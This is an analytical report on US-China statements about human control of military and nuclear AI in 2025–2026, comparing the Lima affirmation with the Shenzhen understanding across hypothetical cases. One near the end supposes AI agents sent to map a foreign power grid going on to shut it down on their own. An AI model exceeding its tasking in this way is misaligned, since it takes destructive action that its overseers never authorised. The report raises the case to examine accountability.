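At the September summit, the two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on "crisis communication and prevention" soon, and to keep working together to find the remains of missing American service members in China. China's government listed this agreement below its eight numbered items. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported only these points, without a signing date or any details of the memorandum's contents.

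ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, cited the Chinese foreign ministry's one-page readout as its source for the memorandum and described the readout as light on details. According to the report's opening, both governments planned to speed up work on military crisis communications. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the AP that the attention to military dialogue and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" than the two leaders' personal relationship.

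Crisis communication of this sort usually means arrangements for commanders to reach each other after, say, a collision between ships or aircraft. China's list does not connect the memorandum to AI and covers the incident channel separately, but the two could easily overlap. If a software fault led an American drone to fire on a Chinese patrol boat, the event would be both an AI incident and a military crisis. The published texts don't specify which line to use, and the trade officials who negotiated the incident channel would not be the ones responsible for recalling the drone.

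### The missing November round

No record has been found that the dialogue's next round took place, or of who led it or what was on its agenda. He Lifeng, Bessent and Greer could have prepared for it in a video call on 6 November. They discussed carrying out the presidents' agreements from Beijing and Washington, but the Chinese account of the call, Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026), does not mention AI. On 24 November, five days after the presidents met in Shenzhen, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the dialogue should discuss next, still listed the round as scheduled for November.

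The round may still have happened. Bessent had said in September that officials would discuss AI again in Shenzhen, so the two governments may have counted their talks there as the next exchange. They may also have met without announcing it. If they kept the September arrangement, He and Bessent would have led the round.

It is equally unclear whether military uses were on the agenda. "Risks and benefits" is broad enough to include them, but Bessent's preview on 10 November did not specifically mention armed forces. It covered incident alerts, the testing of advanced models before release and keeping "human judgment firmly in command of this technology". If Trump and Xi did settle a rule on military AI nine days later, they did so without either government having publicly assigned the subject to the dialogue.

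## The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026 on military AI

Officials may or may not have held their November round, but the two presidents discussed AI themselves in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. It was their third meeting of the year. The terms of their understanding on military AI have to be pieced together from a speech Bessent gave beforehand, a Chinese news agency's report of the talks, Trump's remarks over two days and Bessent's interview on 20 November.

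### Before the meeting

Bessent spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, the week before he left for China. He said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new AI dialogue, which was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". His phrase about human judgment staying in command of AI came in a list of subjects on which he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a syndicated news report. Such an exchange would not commit either government to follow the practices it described. He also said the two countries would need to take on "new areas of risk management" as the technology advanced, but he did not name military use as one of them.

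Beijing disclosed even less. On 16 November foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called for international cooperation on governing AI and said China was still in contact with Washington about a possible summit, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026). The same day, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power.

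### What Xi and Trump said on 19 November

The Chinese account came out that evening. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The report does not mention weapons, armed forces or military decisions in connection with AI. Xi had used almost the same words at the White House in September, and they appear in the headline of Stan's report on that meeting, *‘Always under human control’* (2026).

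Xinhua reported that the two sides "agreed to map out an action plan" for what Beijing calls a constructive relationship of strategic stability, but it attributed the sentence on AI, about what the two countries "should" do, to Xi alone. It reported remarks by Trump on the relationship and on Taiwan, but none on AI. On this evidence, Xi asked for human control of AI in general, and Trump's answer is unknown.

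The missing military clause may mean less than it seems to. Xinhua's English report on Shenzhen is fairly short, so a fuller Chinese text could contain more. After Lima, Beijing put its sentence on military AI only in the spokesperson's later overview. But all of Beijing's accounts of Lima included the nuclear sentence, whereas the English report that the Chinese government put on its website omits this much broader commitment.

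Trump gave his account to the American broadcaster NBC the same day. "We talked about SI, and we agreed that we both have a strong interest," he said, as quoted in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He added, "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails," but said they "didn't get into the definition" of "minimum".

The quotations describe an opinion that the two men shared, although the headline presents it as an agreement to set up guardrails. Trump's quoted words may also not be exact. BigGo Finance converts its dollar figures into yen, which suggests that its report was translated from Japanese and that his remarks may have been translated into Japanese and back.

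Even so, Trump's position had moved since September. His post about leaving AI as it was, written before the Washington summit, had added, "That is China's position also," as Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quoted from a Bloomberg report. In November he described both leaders as preferring at least some limits.

But on 19 November he also said he still opposed strong rules that seek "to control and suppress SI", and added, "Frankly, I won't allow that." Like his reluctance in September, this does not necessarily rule out a limit on military use, which would restrict commanders rather than AI companies.

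### Bessent's three formulations

On Friday 20 November, back from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the agreement on military AI was among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. Reuters quotes him putting its content in three ways:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

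Bessent gave the first two in a single sentence, which he began by saying how important it was that the two presidents had agreed. He gave the third when he turned to competition between the two countries. He treated all three as the same agreement, although the first applies to "any" military decision and the others only to "major" actions or operations.

Reuters also reports, in its own words, that the agreement requires human involvement "and other safeguards". Neither the story nor any quotation from Bessent explains what these are. He may have meant the incident alerts and the testing of new models that he had discussed on 10 November, or the phrase may be a reporter's summary of something he said less precisely. Until one of the governments explains the phrase, human involvement is the only known safeguard.

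Bessent introduced the third formulation with the words "when it says that both sides agree", which may mean he was describing a document. If there is an agreed text, or even an American summary of the conversation, the understanding may be firmer than it looks from a television interview. But people speaking live often say "it says" loosely, and Bessent did not name any document in the remarks that Reuters quotes.

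There are good reasons to take his account seriously. He led the American side of the AI talks, and he knew enough about the presidents' meeting to tell CNBC that a spying scandal involving the chipmaker Nvidia had not come up. When he disclosed the AI dialogue in May, China confirmed it within a week. The word "major" also slightly supports his account, because someone exaggerating a friendly conversation would have had little reason to add a qualifier that shrinks the achievement.

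But he had an incentive to make the conversation sound like a deal, because an understanding on military AI was one of the few new results he could report. Officials had said before the trip that the two sides would announce no tariff agreements, and Bessent offered only a "robust discussion" of trade, with no specifics.

### The search for a written version

The White House published a fact sheet on the trip, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026), on the morning of 20 November. Although its title puts money first, the fact sheet is the most likely place for a written American version of the understanding. Indirect evidence suggests that it probably does not contain one. Reuters' story came out about two hours later and attributed the understanding only to Bessent's interview, whereas a reporter would normally prefer to quote a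 White House document if it contained the same point.

A day earlier, the White House had released *President Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path Ahead* (2026), which promoted an interview Trump had given to Fox News from Shenzhen. It was not a readout of his talks with Xi, and no American readout of those talks has turned up.

Trump did not formally take questions in China, although presidents usually do on foreign trips (Ordoñez, 2026, *Trump holds press conference after meeting with Xi and Putin*). Reporters in Lima had been able to question Sullivan on the day of the meeting, but after Shenzhen they had to wait until the next day, when Trump held a news conference at the White House.

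There he said that he and Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails" on AI, according to CBS News' live report *Trump holds White House news conference after meeting Xi and Putin* (2026). This is important support for Bessent's claim that the leaders agreed on something, because the president himself was now claiming an agreement and not just a shared interest. "Joint" also suggests that both countries would accept the same limits. But a guardrail could be a test that a new model has to pass before release, a duty to report accidents, or a limit on weapons, so the phrase does not confirm Bessent's wording.

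Trump also told reporters that he, Xi and Putin had discussed the "responsibility" of being the three largest nuclear powers. That conversation was separate from the understanding on military AI, which Bessent attributed to Trump and Xi alone. Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reported that the three-way meeting ended with agreements on energy and nuclear risks.

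By early December, two weeks after the CNBC interview, no public Chinese denial of Bessent's account had surfaced, nor any confirmation like the one in May. China may accept the account and see no need to repeat it, or it may consider the account exaggerated but not want a quarrel before another summit due in mid-December. A spokesperson may also have addressed the question in an answer that the foreign press did not report.

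The two militaries would have to carry out the understanding, but Reuters' story includes no comment from the Pentagon or any Chinese official. It is therefore unclear whether Bessent was describing an instruction that American commanders would receive or a principle that their existing procedures were already supposed to meet.

### How the accounts fit together

Trump said on 19 November that he and Xi had not defined their minimum guardrails. A day later, Bessent described a fairly specific rule. Both accounts could be accurate if Trump meant guardrails for AI in general and the leaders had dealt with military use separately. Diplomats often prepare a point like this in advance for leaders to approve, and Trump might not have thought of the military rule as part of the same subject.

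The other explanation is that the rule became more precise in the retelling. Xi said that AI should always remain under human control. If Trump agreed, an American official could reasonably conclude that the two men had ruled out machines that start wars by themselves, and could honestly describe that to a television audience as an agreement on "major military actions". In that case, Xi would have endorsed a broad principle about the technology, and the military rule would be an American interpretation of it.

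The evidence does not settle which explanation is right. It is fairly safe to conclude that the presidents discussed AI and that both favour some form of human control or restraint. It is plausible that Xi accepted a particular limit on military action, but for now that claim depends on Bessent's word, though Chinese officials could confirm or deny it publicly.

### Military restraint alongside the AI race

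Bessent insisted that competition over AI would not affect the understanding. Both sides had agreed to keep a human involved, he said, and that had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he said that American AI companies had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that were being used in cyberattacks. He also said that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips.

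He has a reasonable case. A requirement that a person approve an attack does not oblige either country to slow its research, share its models or sell chips to the other. The United States tightened its chip restrictions only three days before the presidents met, and according to Bessent they still reached the understanding. Rivals can have a common interest in avoiding an accidental war even when they agree on little else, as Washington and Moscow did when they set up their direct line in 1963, in the middle of a nuclear arms race.

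The separation becomes harder to maintain if automation itself gives one side an advantage in battle. Suppose Chinese commanders believed that American drones could attack ships without human approval, and that their own forces were losing seconds because a person had to confirm each shot. They would be under strong pressure to stop requiring confirmation, whatever their president had said in Shenzhen. Each side's restraint therefore depends partly on believing that the other is also showing restraint, which is harder in a race where each government describes the other's AI as a threat.

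### Reactions

The main criticism is that nobody has said how the understanding would work. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) made this point on the technology site TechRadar eight days after Bessent's interview. The criticism is fair, although it applies to many statements by leaders, including the Lima affirmation, which also lacked definitions and procedures. In Lima, though, the two governments published a sentence that their officials could interpret. A military planner who wanted to follow the Shenzhen understanding would first have to choose among Bessent's three formulations.

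Retellings have also overstated the understanding. Udinmwen's title puts humans "in charge" of military AI, and the article's summary keeps them "in the loop" for major decisions, but Bessent said only that they should be "involved". Some later accounts of the Lima affirmation exaggerated it similarly.

In *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts told the Singapore broadcaster CNA that the new chip restrictions, the unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington would test a fragile détente. The piece appeared before Bessent's interview, so they were not commenting on the military understanding. The same pressures affect it too, because an unwritten agreement between two presidents has little to protect it if they fall out.

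Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could put the rule on military AI in writing there, or in the action plan that Xinhua says the two sides agreed to draw up. Bessent told CNBC that he was approaching the Miami meeting with "a very realistic point of view".

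## Whether the nuclear pledge was repeated after 2024

Neither government appears to have renounced the sentence on nuclear weapons that Xi agreed with Biden in Lima, but no record has turned up of the two governments repeating it together in 2025 or 2026. They have instead made separate statements about human control, and the American ones are much more explicit about nuclear weapons. If Trump and Xi put a rule on military AI in writing in Miami, they could start from the Lima sentence.

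| Date | Statement | Made by | Human control over nuclear use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | Lima affirmation | United States and China | Yes |
| October 2025 | Explanation of a UN vote | United States, France and United Kingdom | Yes, including the steps before and after the decision |
| November 2025 | White paper on arms control | China | By implication |
| May 2026 | Report for a treaty conference | United States | Yes, including the steps before and after the decision |
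| September 2026 | Summit outcomes on AI | United States and China, in parallel texts | Absent |
| November 2026 | Declaration toward Peace | United States, China and Russia | Absent |

### What each government said on its own

The Trump administration's clearest statement dates from May 2026, in its national report for the review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty's members meet about every five years to assess how it is working. According to the Arms Control Association's factsheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the administration promised in the report to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. That is very close to the wording of Biden's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so the policy survived the change of president.

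The promise covers more than the Lima affirmation did, but it concerns only American forces. Chinese officials could learn from it that the United States still meant to keep people in charge of its own weapons, but not whether Trump considered himself party to a joint position with Xi.

China's nearest equivalent is a white paper on arms control from November 2025. It states that humans must take "the ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control, to prevent unauthorised actions. That presumably includes nuclear missiles, but preventing unauthorised actions mostly means stopping a weapon from firing without an order. The Lima affirmation is about who decides to give the order. The passage that the Arms Control Association quotes does not mention that decision.

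It is unclear what China told the NPT conference. The factsheet, last reviewed in July 2026, covers the American, French and Russian national reports but includes nothing from China later than the white paper. This is weak evidence that China said nothing, because the compilers may have missed a statement or thought it added nothing. Russia stated in its report, according to an unofficial translation, that human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" in its handling of nuclear weapons.

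India and Pakistan have also backed the principle. The association describes "a broad but loose consensus" on keeping a human in the loop, but it found no agreed definitions and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to apply the principle. American and Chinese officials did meet on related subjects. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Bessent said during the May 2026 summit that the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors. Arms Control Today reported that officials also met quietly on the sidelines of multilateral gatherings in 2026 to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing.

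### The UN resolution on AI in nuclear command

In late 2025, other governments gave Washington and Beijing a chance to endorse the Lima affirmation again. Mexico began consultations in July on a UN General Assembly resolution about AI in nuclear command and submitted a draft in October with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, according to the United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23.

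The preamble quotes the Lima affirmation and urges "other similar explicit declarations". It places the affirmation "in the context of the development of artificial intelligence technology in the military field", a connection that the American and Chinese texts made only through the surrounding paragraph. The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), goes well beyond the Lima affirmation. The Assembly demands "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems for as long as nuclear weapons exist. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies stating that systems containing AI will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to tell other governments, voluntarily, how they carry out those policies. It also calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures,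 and puts the subject on the agenda for its 2026 session.

The resolution would require human oversight of a communications network that used AI to reroute launch messages around damaged links. The Lima affirmation would not cover this network, because the network would not be deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. A government could therefore still support the Lima affirmation while considering the resolution too broad.

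The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, France, the United Kingdom, Russia, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China, India and Pakistan abstained. The Assembly had quoted the joint words of the United States and China, but neither they nor any other nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The resolution is not legally binding, but Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani, writing for RSIS, a Singapore research institute, suspect that its opponents wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct.

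### Why Washington opposed it and Beijing abstained

The Trump administration voted against the text in committee on 31 October. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered afterwards on behalf of France, Britain and the United States, objected that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. The three countries then restated their pledge to keep human control and involvement in nuclear decisions, but they did not mention the Lima affirmation with China, which the text welcomed.

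The complaint about AI's benefits has some basis. The preamble discusses opportunities, but mainly for verifying disarmament and making it more transparent, and it does not mention that AI might help officers recognise a false alarm. Other governments raised similar concerns. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatically generated transcript, Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, and Switzerland thought the text could have explained how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. But Switzerland still voted in favour, so the flaw was not necessarily a reason to oppose the resolution.

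The administration was also becoming more hostile to UN work on military AI. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States voted against a broader resolution on the subject after supporting a similar one in 2024. American diplomats said the broader text risked "creating a global governance regime". They did not give that reason for opposing the nuclear resolution, but it probably influenced both votes.

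In the United States' *Explanation of vote* (2025) on other nuclear drafts, American diplomats said that a shortage of "conferences, working groups, or joint statements" was not the obstacle to disarmament, and blamed China and Russia for failing to engage in meaningful arms control. The statement was not about the Lima pledge, but officials who thought this way had little reason to seek another joint declaration with Beijing.

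China's reasons are harder to establish. Mennesson and Harjani write that its reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear-armed states, but they don't quote it. The day before the committee vote, a Chinese diplomat objected to a separate Japanese draft, partly because it would make nuclear transparency a uniform standard, and said that countries should take such measures voluntarily (United Nations, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025, also a machine transcript). If China applied the same reasoning to Mexico's draft, it may have objected to the call to publish nuclear doctrine rather than to human control itself. Abstaining would also have let Chinese diplomats avoid voting against a resolution that quoted Xi's own commitment.

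A government could accept the principle without supporting the resolution, as India did. India's representative said that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons, but that the country had abstained because states lacked a common understanding of some of the concepts. The votes therefore don't show that either the United States or China had abandoned the Lima affirmation. Australia, which voted in favour, said that the resolution supported the "existing commitments" of China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, so at least one American ally still regarded the commitment as current nearly a year after Biden and Xi made it.

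Egypt's representative was less forgiving, regretting that Mexico had given up much of the draft's original ambition in search of agreement and that the nuclear-weapon states had still not supported it.

### The Declaration toward Peace

The Shenzhen summit in November 2026 offered a more prominent occasion to repeat the pledge, because Trump, Xi and Putin put their names to a joint text that dealt partly with nuclear weapons. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives it in full. After a short introduction come four numbered points:

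1. The three countries commit to reforming the United Nations.
2. They plan to produce and supply more refined fuel.
3. They stress the immunity of state officials and warn the International Criminal Court against abusing its jurisdiction.
4. They reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

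The text does not mention AI, human control or nuclear command. The White House also published the declaration, as *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026).

In *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, a hostile line-by-line commentary for Newsweek, Croucher (2026) points out that the promised dialogue has no date, venue or agenda. Croucher contrasts it with the 1987 summit, where Reagan and Gorbachev endorsed a deal to open nuclear risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow. Summit statements can evidently include practical measures when the governments have negotiated them.

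Daryl Kimball, the executive director of the Arms Control Association, called the line about nuclear war "positive" but added, "We need much more than rhetoric." He wanted "action on disarmament diplomacy", according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin himself played down the declaration, telling reporters afterwards that it did not set ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with its decisions. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the three countries would keep coordinating at working level, so officials could still give the dialogue more substance later.

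Russia's participation may explain why the declaration omits human control. A year earlier, Russia's representative had told the UN that states did not agree on what "human control" meant, and that any commitment using the phrase could be interpreted in different ways. In 2024, Russia had also opposed including the related phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements. Trump and Xi could not have included the Lima wording without Putin's consent. However, Russia's 2026 report to the NPT conference suggests that Putin could have accepted some sentence about human judgement. It is also possible that nobody proposed one.

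Xi did not raise the issue in his published remarks on nuclear weapons that day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit* (2026) quotes him as calling for "every effort" to prevent nuclear war and for countries to adhere to the NPT. In his separate meeting with Trump the same day, he said that AI should always remain under human control. The published accounts do not show him connecting the two subjects as he and Biden had done in Lima.

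### How much the silence matters

The Lima affirmation has no expiry date or renewal procedure, so it did not lapse merely because the two governments went two years without repeating it. A government can leave a political commitment by announcing its withdrawal, as Trump did in 2018 with the Iran nuclear deal, which was also a political commitment rather than a treaty. No similar announcement about the Lima affirmation has surfaced from either government.

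Leaders also leave out positions they still hold. Arms Control Today noted that Xi's statement before the three-way meeting omitted China's traditional condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will join arms control talks. But that same morning, Trump told Fox News that when he asks the Chinese to stop building nuclear weapons, they ask whether he will cut the American arsenal by 2,000. By his account, China was evidently still setting something like the old condition.

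The declaration needed Russian consent and was mostly about other subjects, so the absence of the Lima pledge from it is weak evidence of what Washington and Beijing think of the pledge. Its absence from the September 2026 texts is better evidence. The two governments had agreed on parallel sentences about AI and could have added the sentence on nuclear decisions that both had already published, but did not. This suggests that the nuclear pledge was not a priority for the people running the talks, although they were mainly trade officials and may have thought that nuclear weapons were outside their remit.

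The change of president has also weakened the pledge less than it might have. Xi is still in office, so American diplomats can hold him to his own words. Chinese diplomats cannot hold Trump to Biden's words, but they can quote his administration's 2026 report to the NPT conference, in which it promises more than Biden did in Lima. However, there is no recent sign that the two governments still regard human control as a promise to each other. In a crisis, a Chinese commander worried about American automation would have to rely on a US policy statement that Washington could change without consulting Beijing.

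Repeating the affirmation would help with that but would not guarantee restraint. In January 2022 the leaders of the five NPT nuclear-weapon states, including Putin, reaffirmed that a nuclear war must never be fought. As Croucher notes, Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later and began hinting that it might use nuclear weapons.

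## What the two wordings cover

Neither government has withdrawn the Lima affirmation, so it still stands alongside the Shenzhen understanding. Both cover a nuclear attack, which is a major military action by any definition. The Lima affirmation covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons and sets a fairly demanding standard for it. The standard Bessent described is looser but applies to a much larger set of actions.

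The table compares the Lima sentence, as given in the White House readout, with the phrases that Reuters quoted from Bessent. It shows what each wording would require if officials applied it literally, which may not be what Trump and Xi had in mind. The comparison is limited because American and Chinese officials negotiated over the Lima sentence for more than a year and presumably chose its words with care, while Bessent was speaking in a television interview.

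| Point | Lima affirmation | Shenzhen understanding, in Bessent's words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person's role | "human control" | "involved" |
| What the role applies to | "the decision to use" | "decisions that SI makes"; "actions"; an operation being "launched" |
| Kind of force | "nuclear weapons" | "any military decisions"; "major military actions"; a "major military operation" |
| Mention of AI | None in the sentence itself | "SI" in two of the three versions |

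Bessent's statement that no major operation should be "launched without a human being involved" does not mention AI. Taken literally, it would also apply to operations that don't use AI.

### "Control" and "involved"

Specialists from the two countries have gone further than their governments in defining control. The American experts in the unofficial dialogue with Tsinghua University included "meaningful human control" in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024). Under their definition, operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon and know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that the attack is lawful. The weapon must also be designed and tested, and its operators trained, so that they can control it effectively.

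In Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), the Chinese experts begin with the everyday meaning of 控制 ("control"), which is to master something so that it stays within bounds. They write that this requires a clear and accurate assessment of the thing and the ability to correct the process. The Chinese text of the Lima affirmation uses the same word.

On either definition, a leader who approves a launch with no means of judging the evidence is not fully in control. But neither glossary binds governments. Brookings states that its definitions are not official, and the Lima sentence omits the word "meaningful". *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025), an opinion article in Modern Diplomacy, complained that the two sides had no agreed glossary and that the Americans did not use the term "meaningful human control". American officials do prefer the word "judgement",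 but the American experts' glossary includes "meaningful human control".

There is no known comparable definition of "involved". The word covers an officer who approves each shot and, arguably, one who switches a system on in the morning and leaves the room. It does not specify how much the person must know, how long they must have to think, or whether they must be able to refuse.

Bessent's wording also gives people a smaller role than the Lima sentence, in which they control the decision. He spoke of people being involved in "military decisions that SI makes", which implies that the machine decides. But it would be unfair to read much into the phrasing of a live interview, especially as Bessent added that AI should not be "autonomous" for major actions.

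That addition could be stricter than "involved". The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, which the Brookings glossary uses, includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. If Bessent meant the word in that sense, a supervisor who could override the system would not be enough for a major action, even though the supervisor would be involved. He more likely meant it in the everyday sense of a machine acting with nobody taking part, in which case the addition changes little.

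The earlier allied pledge and Seoul text both called for control and involvement, but the Lima affirmation uses only the word "control" and Bessent's account uses only "involved".

### The decision, the launch and the word "major"

The Lima affirmation covers "the decision to use" nuclear weapons, which is a small part of nuclear command. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) treats warning, decision support and targeting as separate subsystems. Software could do nearly all the work in each while a president still makes the final choice.

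Within those limits, though, the natural reading of "use" is that a person must decide on every use of nuclear weapons during a war, including any that follow the first. "Launched" is weaker because an operation starts only once. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that in the war with Iran, the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short period with the help of the Maven targeting software. A president who ordered such a campaign would satisfy the "launched" version on the first day, even if no one looked at the strikes that followed.

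Bessent's phrases also differ in how much military activity they cover. "Any military decisions" would include software rerouting a supply convoy or assigning a drone to a patrol, so it would affect almost every unit that uses AI. "Major military actions" would exclude those uses and much ordinary combat, and would perhaps affect only senior commanders.

Reuters' report does not define "major", and no definition from either government has been found. Udinmwen's headline changed the phrase to "major military strikes", which could exclude a blockade or a cyberattack. Size is one possible test, but a single missile fired at an aircraft carrier would be a small action with enormous consequences. It is also unclear whether 500 minor drone attacks in one night would together count as a major one.

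Specialists can set more exact thresholds for words like "major". The Brookings glossary, for example, defines a catastrophic risk partly as one that would permanently harm at least 20 per cent of a nation's population, though that figure is far too high for "major".

Leaders may prefer to leave "major" undefined, which could let each military decide that its own automated systems don't qualify. Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations described a similar result with "strategic stability", another phrase from the May 2026 summit, as "a mutually useful ambiguity", because both governments claimed stability and meant different things by it.

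### Six situations

The table compares the two wordings in particular cases. "Open" means the wording does not settle whether the conduct is acceptable.

| Situation | Lima affirmation | Shenzhen understanding | Deciding words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software issues a nuclear launch order | Rules it out | Rules it out if no person took part | "control", "involved" |
| A president launches because of a false AI warning | Covers the decision; leaves the warning open | Satisfied by the president's part | "decision", "involved" |
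| Drones choose targets in an operation a person began | Does not apply | Open: Bessent's versions conflict | "launched", "any" |
| A missile defence system fires automatically | Does not apply | Open, probably allowed | "major" |
| AI agents start a destructive cyberattack | Does not apply | Open | "major", "launched" |
| A conventional strike hits nuclear forces, using an AI target list approved in seconds | Does not apply | Applies, but the approval probably satisfies it | "use", "involved" |

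If software decided to fire nuclear missiles and sent the order by itself, that would violate both wordings. A harder case is a system that a leader programs in peacetime to launch if it detects nuclear explosions and loses contact with the capital. When the order goes out, nobody can judge the situation or refuse. That would violate the Lima affirmation on most readings of "control", although a government could argue that the leader had made the decision in advance. The government could defend the system much more easily under the 2026 wording, "involved", because a person chose the rule.

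Suppose an AI system falsely warns of an incoming attack, and the president believes it and retaliates. The president made the decision and could have refused, so the retaliation satisfies the Lima affirmation in its narrow sense. The American promise on "informing" a decision covers the warning, but the Lima sentence does not include that word. The president was also involved, which is all that the Shenzhen understanding requires. China could still argue from its experts' definition that a person who cannot assess the warning accurately does not control what follows.

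Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, doubt that AI's speed would leave more time to think here, as it is supposed to. Even a highly accurate system can make a rare mistake, and the consequences would be so terrible that people would have to check every alarm. Checking could use up the minutes the software had saved, particularly if nobody could see how it had reached its conclusion.

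A rough calculation supports their worry. A system that checked for an attack once a minute and raised a false alarm only once in a million checks would produce a false alarm about every two years. Real nuclear attacks are so rare that almost any alarm in peacetime would be false. An American warning officer has less than two minutes to evaluate and report an alert, according to War on the Rocks, a national security publication.

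**Drones inside an operation.** Suppose a commander orders 200 drones to stop enemy ships from crossing a strait, and over the next hour the drones select and attack 60 ships. The Lima affirmation does not apply, because the drones carry no nuclear weapons. The operation meets the "launched" version because a person launched it. It meets the "any military decisions" version only if a person took part in choosing each ship. Whether it meets the "not autonomous" version depends on whether "action" means the whole operation or each attack. The Brookings glossary describes an intelligent swarm as one that coordinates itself under "some degree of mission-level human direction", which is roughly what "launched" would require.

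This is probably the case where the uncertainty matters most to commanders. Both militaries can keep developing weapons that choose their own targets if the rule is "launched", but they would have to put a person back into thousands of small decisions if it is "any".

**Automatic missile defence.** An interceptor is not a nuclear weapon, so the Lima affirmation does not apply even when the incoming missile carries a nuclear warhead. A rule about "any" military decision would cover the interceptor, but ships already carry automatic defences. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2022) contrasted these systems, which did not require a human decision, with American and Chinese nuclear command, which still did. It is hard to believe that Trump and Xi meant to make shipboard defences wait for permission, because a missile that comes over the horizon 25 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres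 per second, reaches the ship in about 83 seconds.

The word "major" could exempt a single defensive shot, which is not normally a major action. But if a ship's system shot down a crewed aircraft by mistake, the shot could become one, because the loss might start a war. Involving an officer would not necessarily prevent such a mistake. The American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Kahn and colleagues write that its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

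**A cyberattack by AI agents.** AI agents are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Suppose a military unit tells some of them to map the computers that run a foreign power grid, and they go on to shut down the grid. The Lima affirmation does not cover this. The White House readout has a separate paragraph on cyberattacks, which reports Biden's complaint about Chinese attacks on civilian infrastructure but no agreement on the subject.

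The Shenzhen understanding covers the attack only if shutting down a grid counts as a major military action. The Chinese experts' first glossary, Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), includes in its definition of weapons the instruments and devices used to destroy an enemy's facilities. Destructive code might fit that definition. But a government could still say that the operation was not military because an intelligence agency ran it.

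Even if the attack counts, it is unclear who launched it, because a person started the agents on the mapping but the agents began the destruction themselves. On a strict reading, the unit broke the rule because nobody was involved in the decision to attack. On a looser reading, the person who started the agents was involved in everything they did. The understanding could perhaps require a commander to approve an attack, but it is less useful against an attack that no commander intended.

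**A conventional strike on nuclear forces.** In this case, software identifies mobile missile launchers and command posts, and an officer approves the list, spending a few seconds on each target. Conventional missiles then destroy part of the other country's nuclear force. The attacker has not used a nuclear weapon, so the Lima affirmation does not apply. The Shenzhen understanding applies because the strike is surely major, but the officer's approval probably satisfies it.

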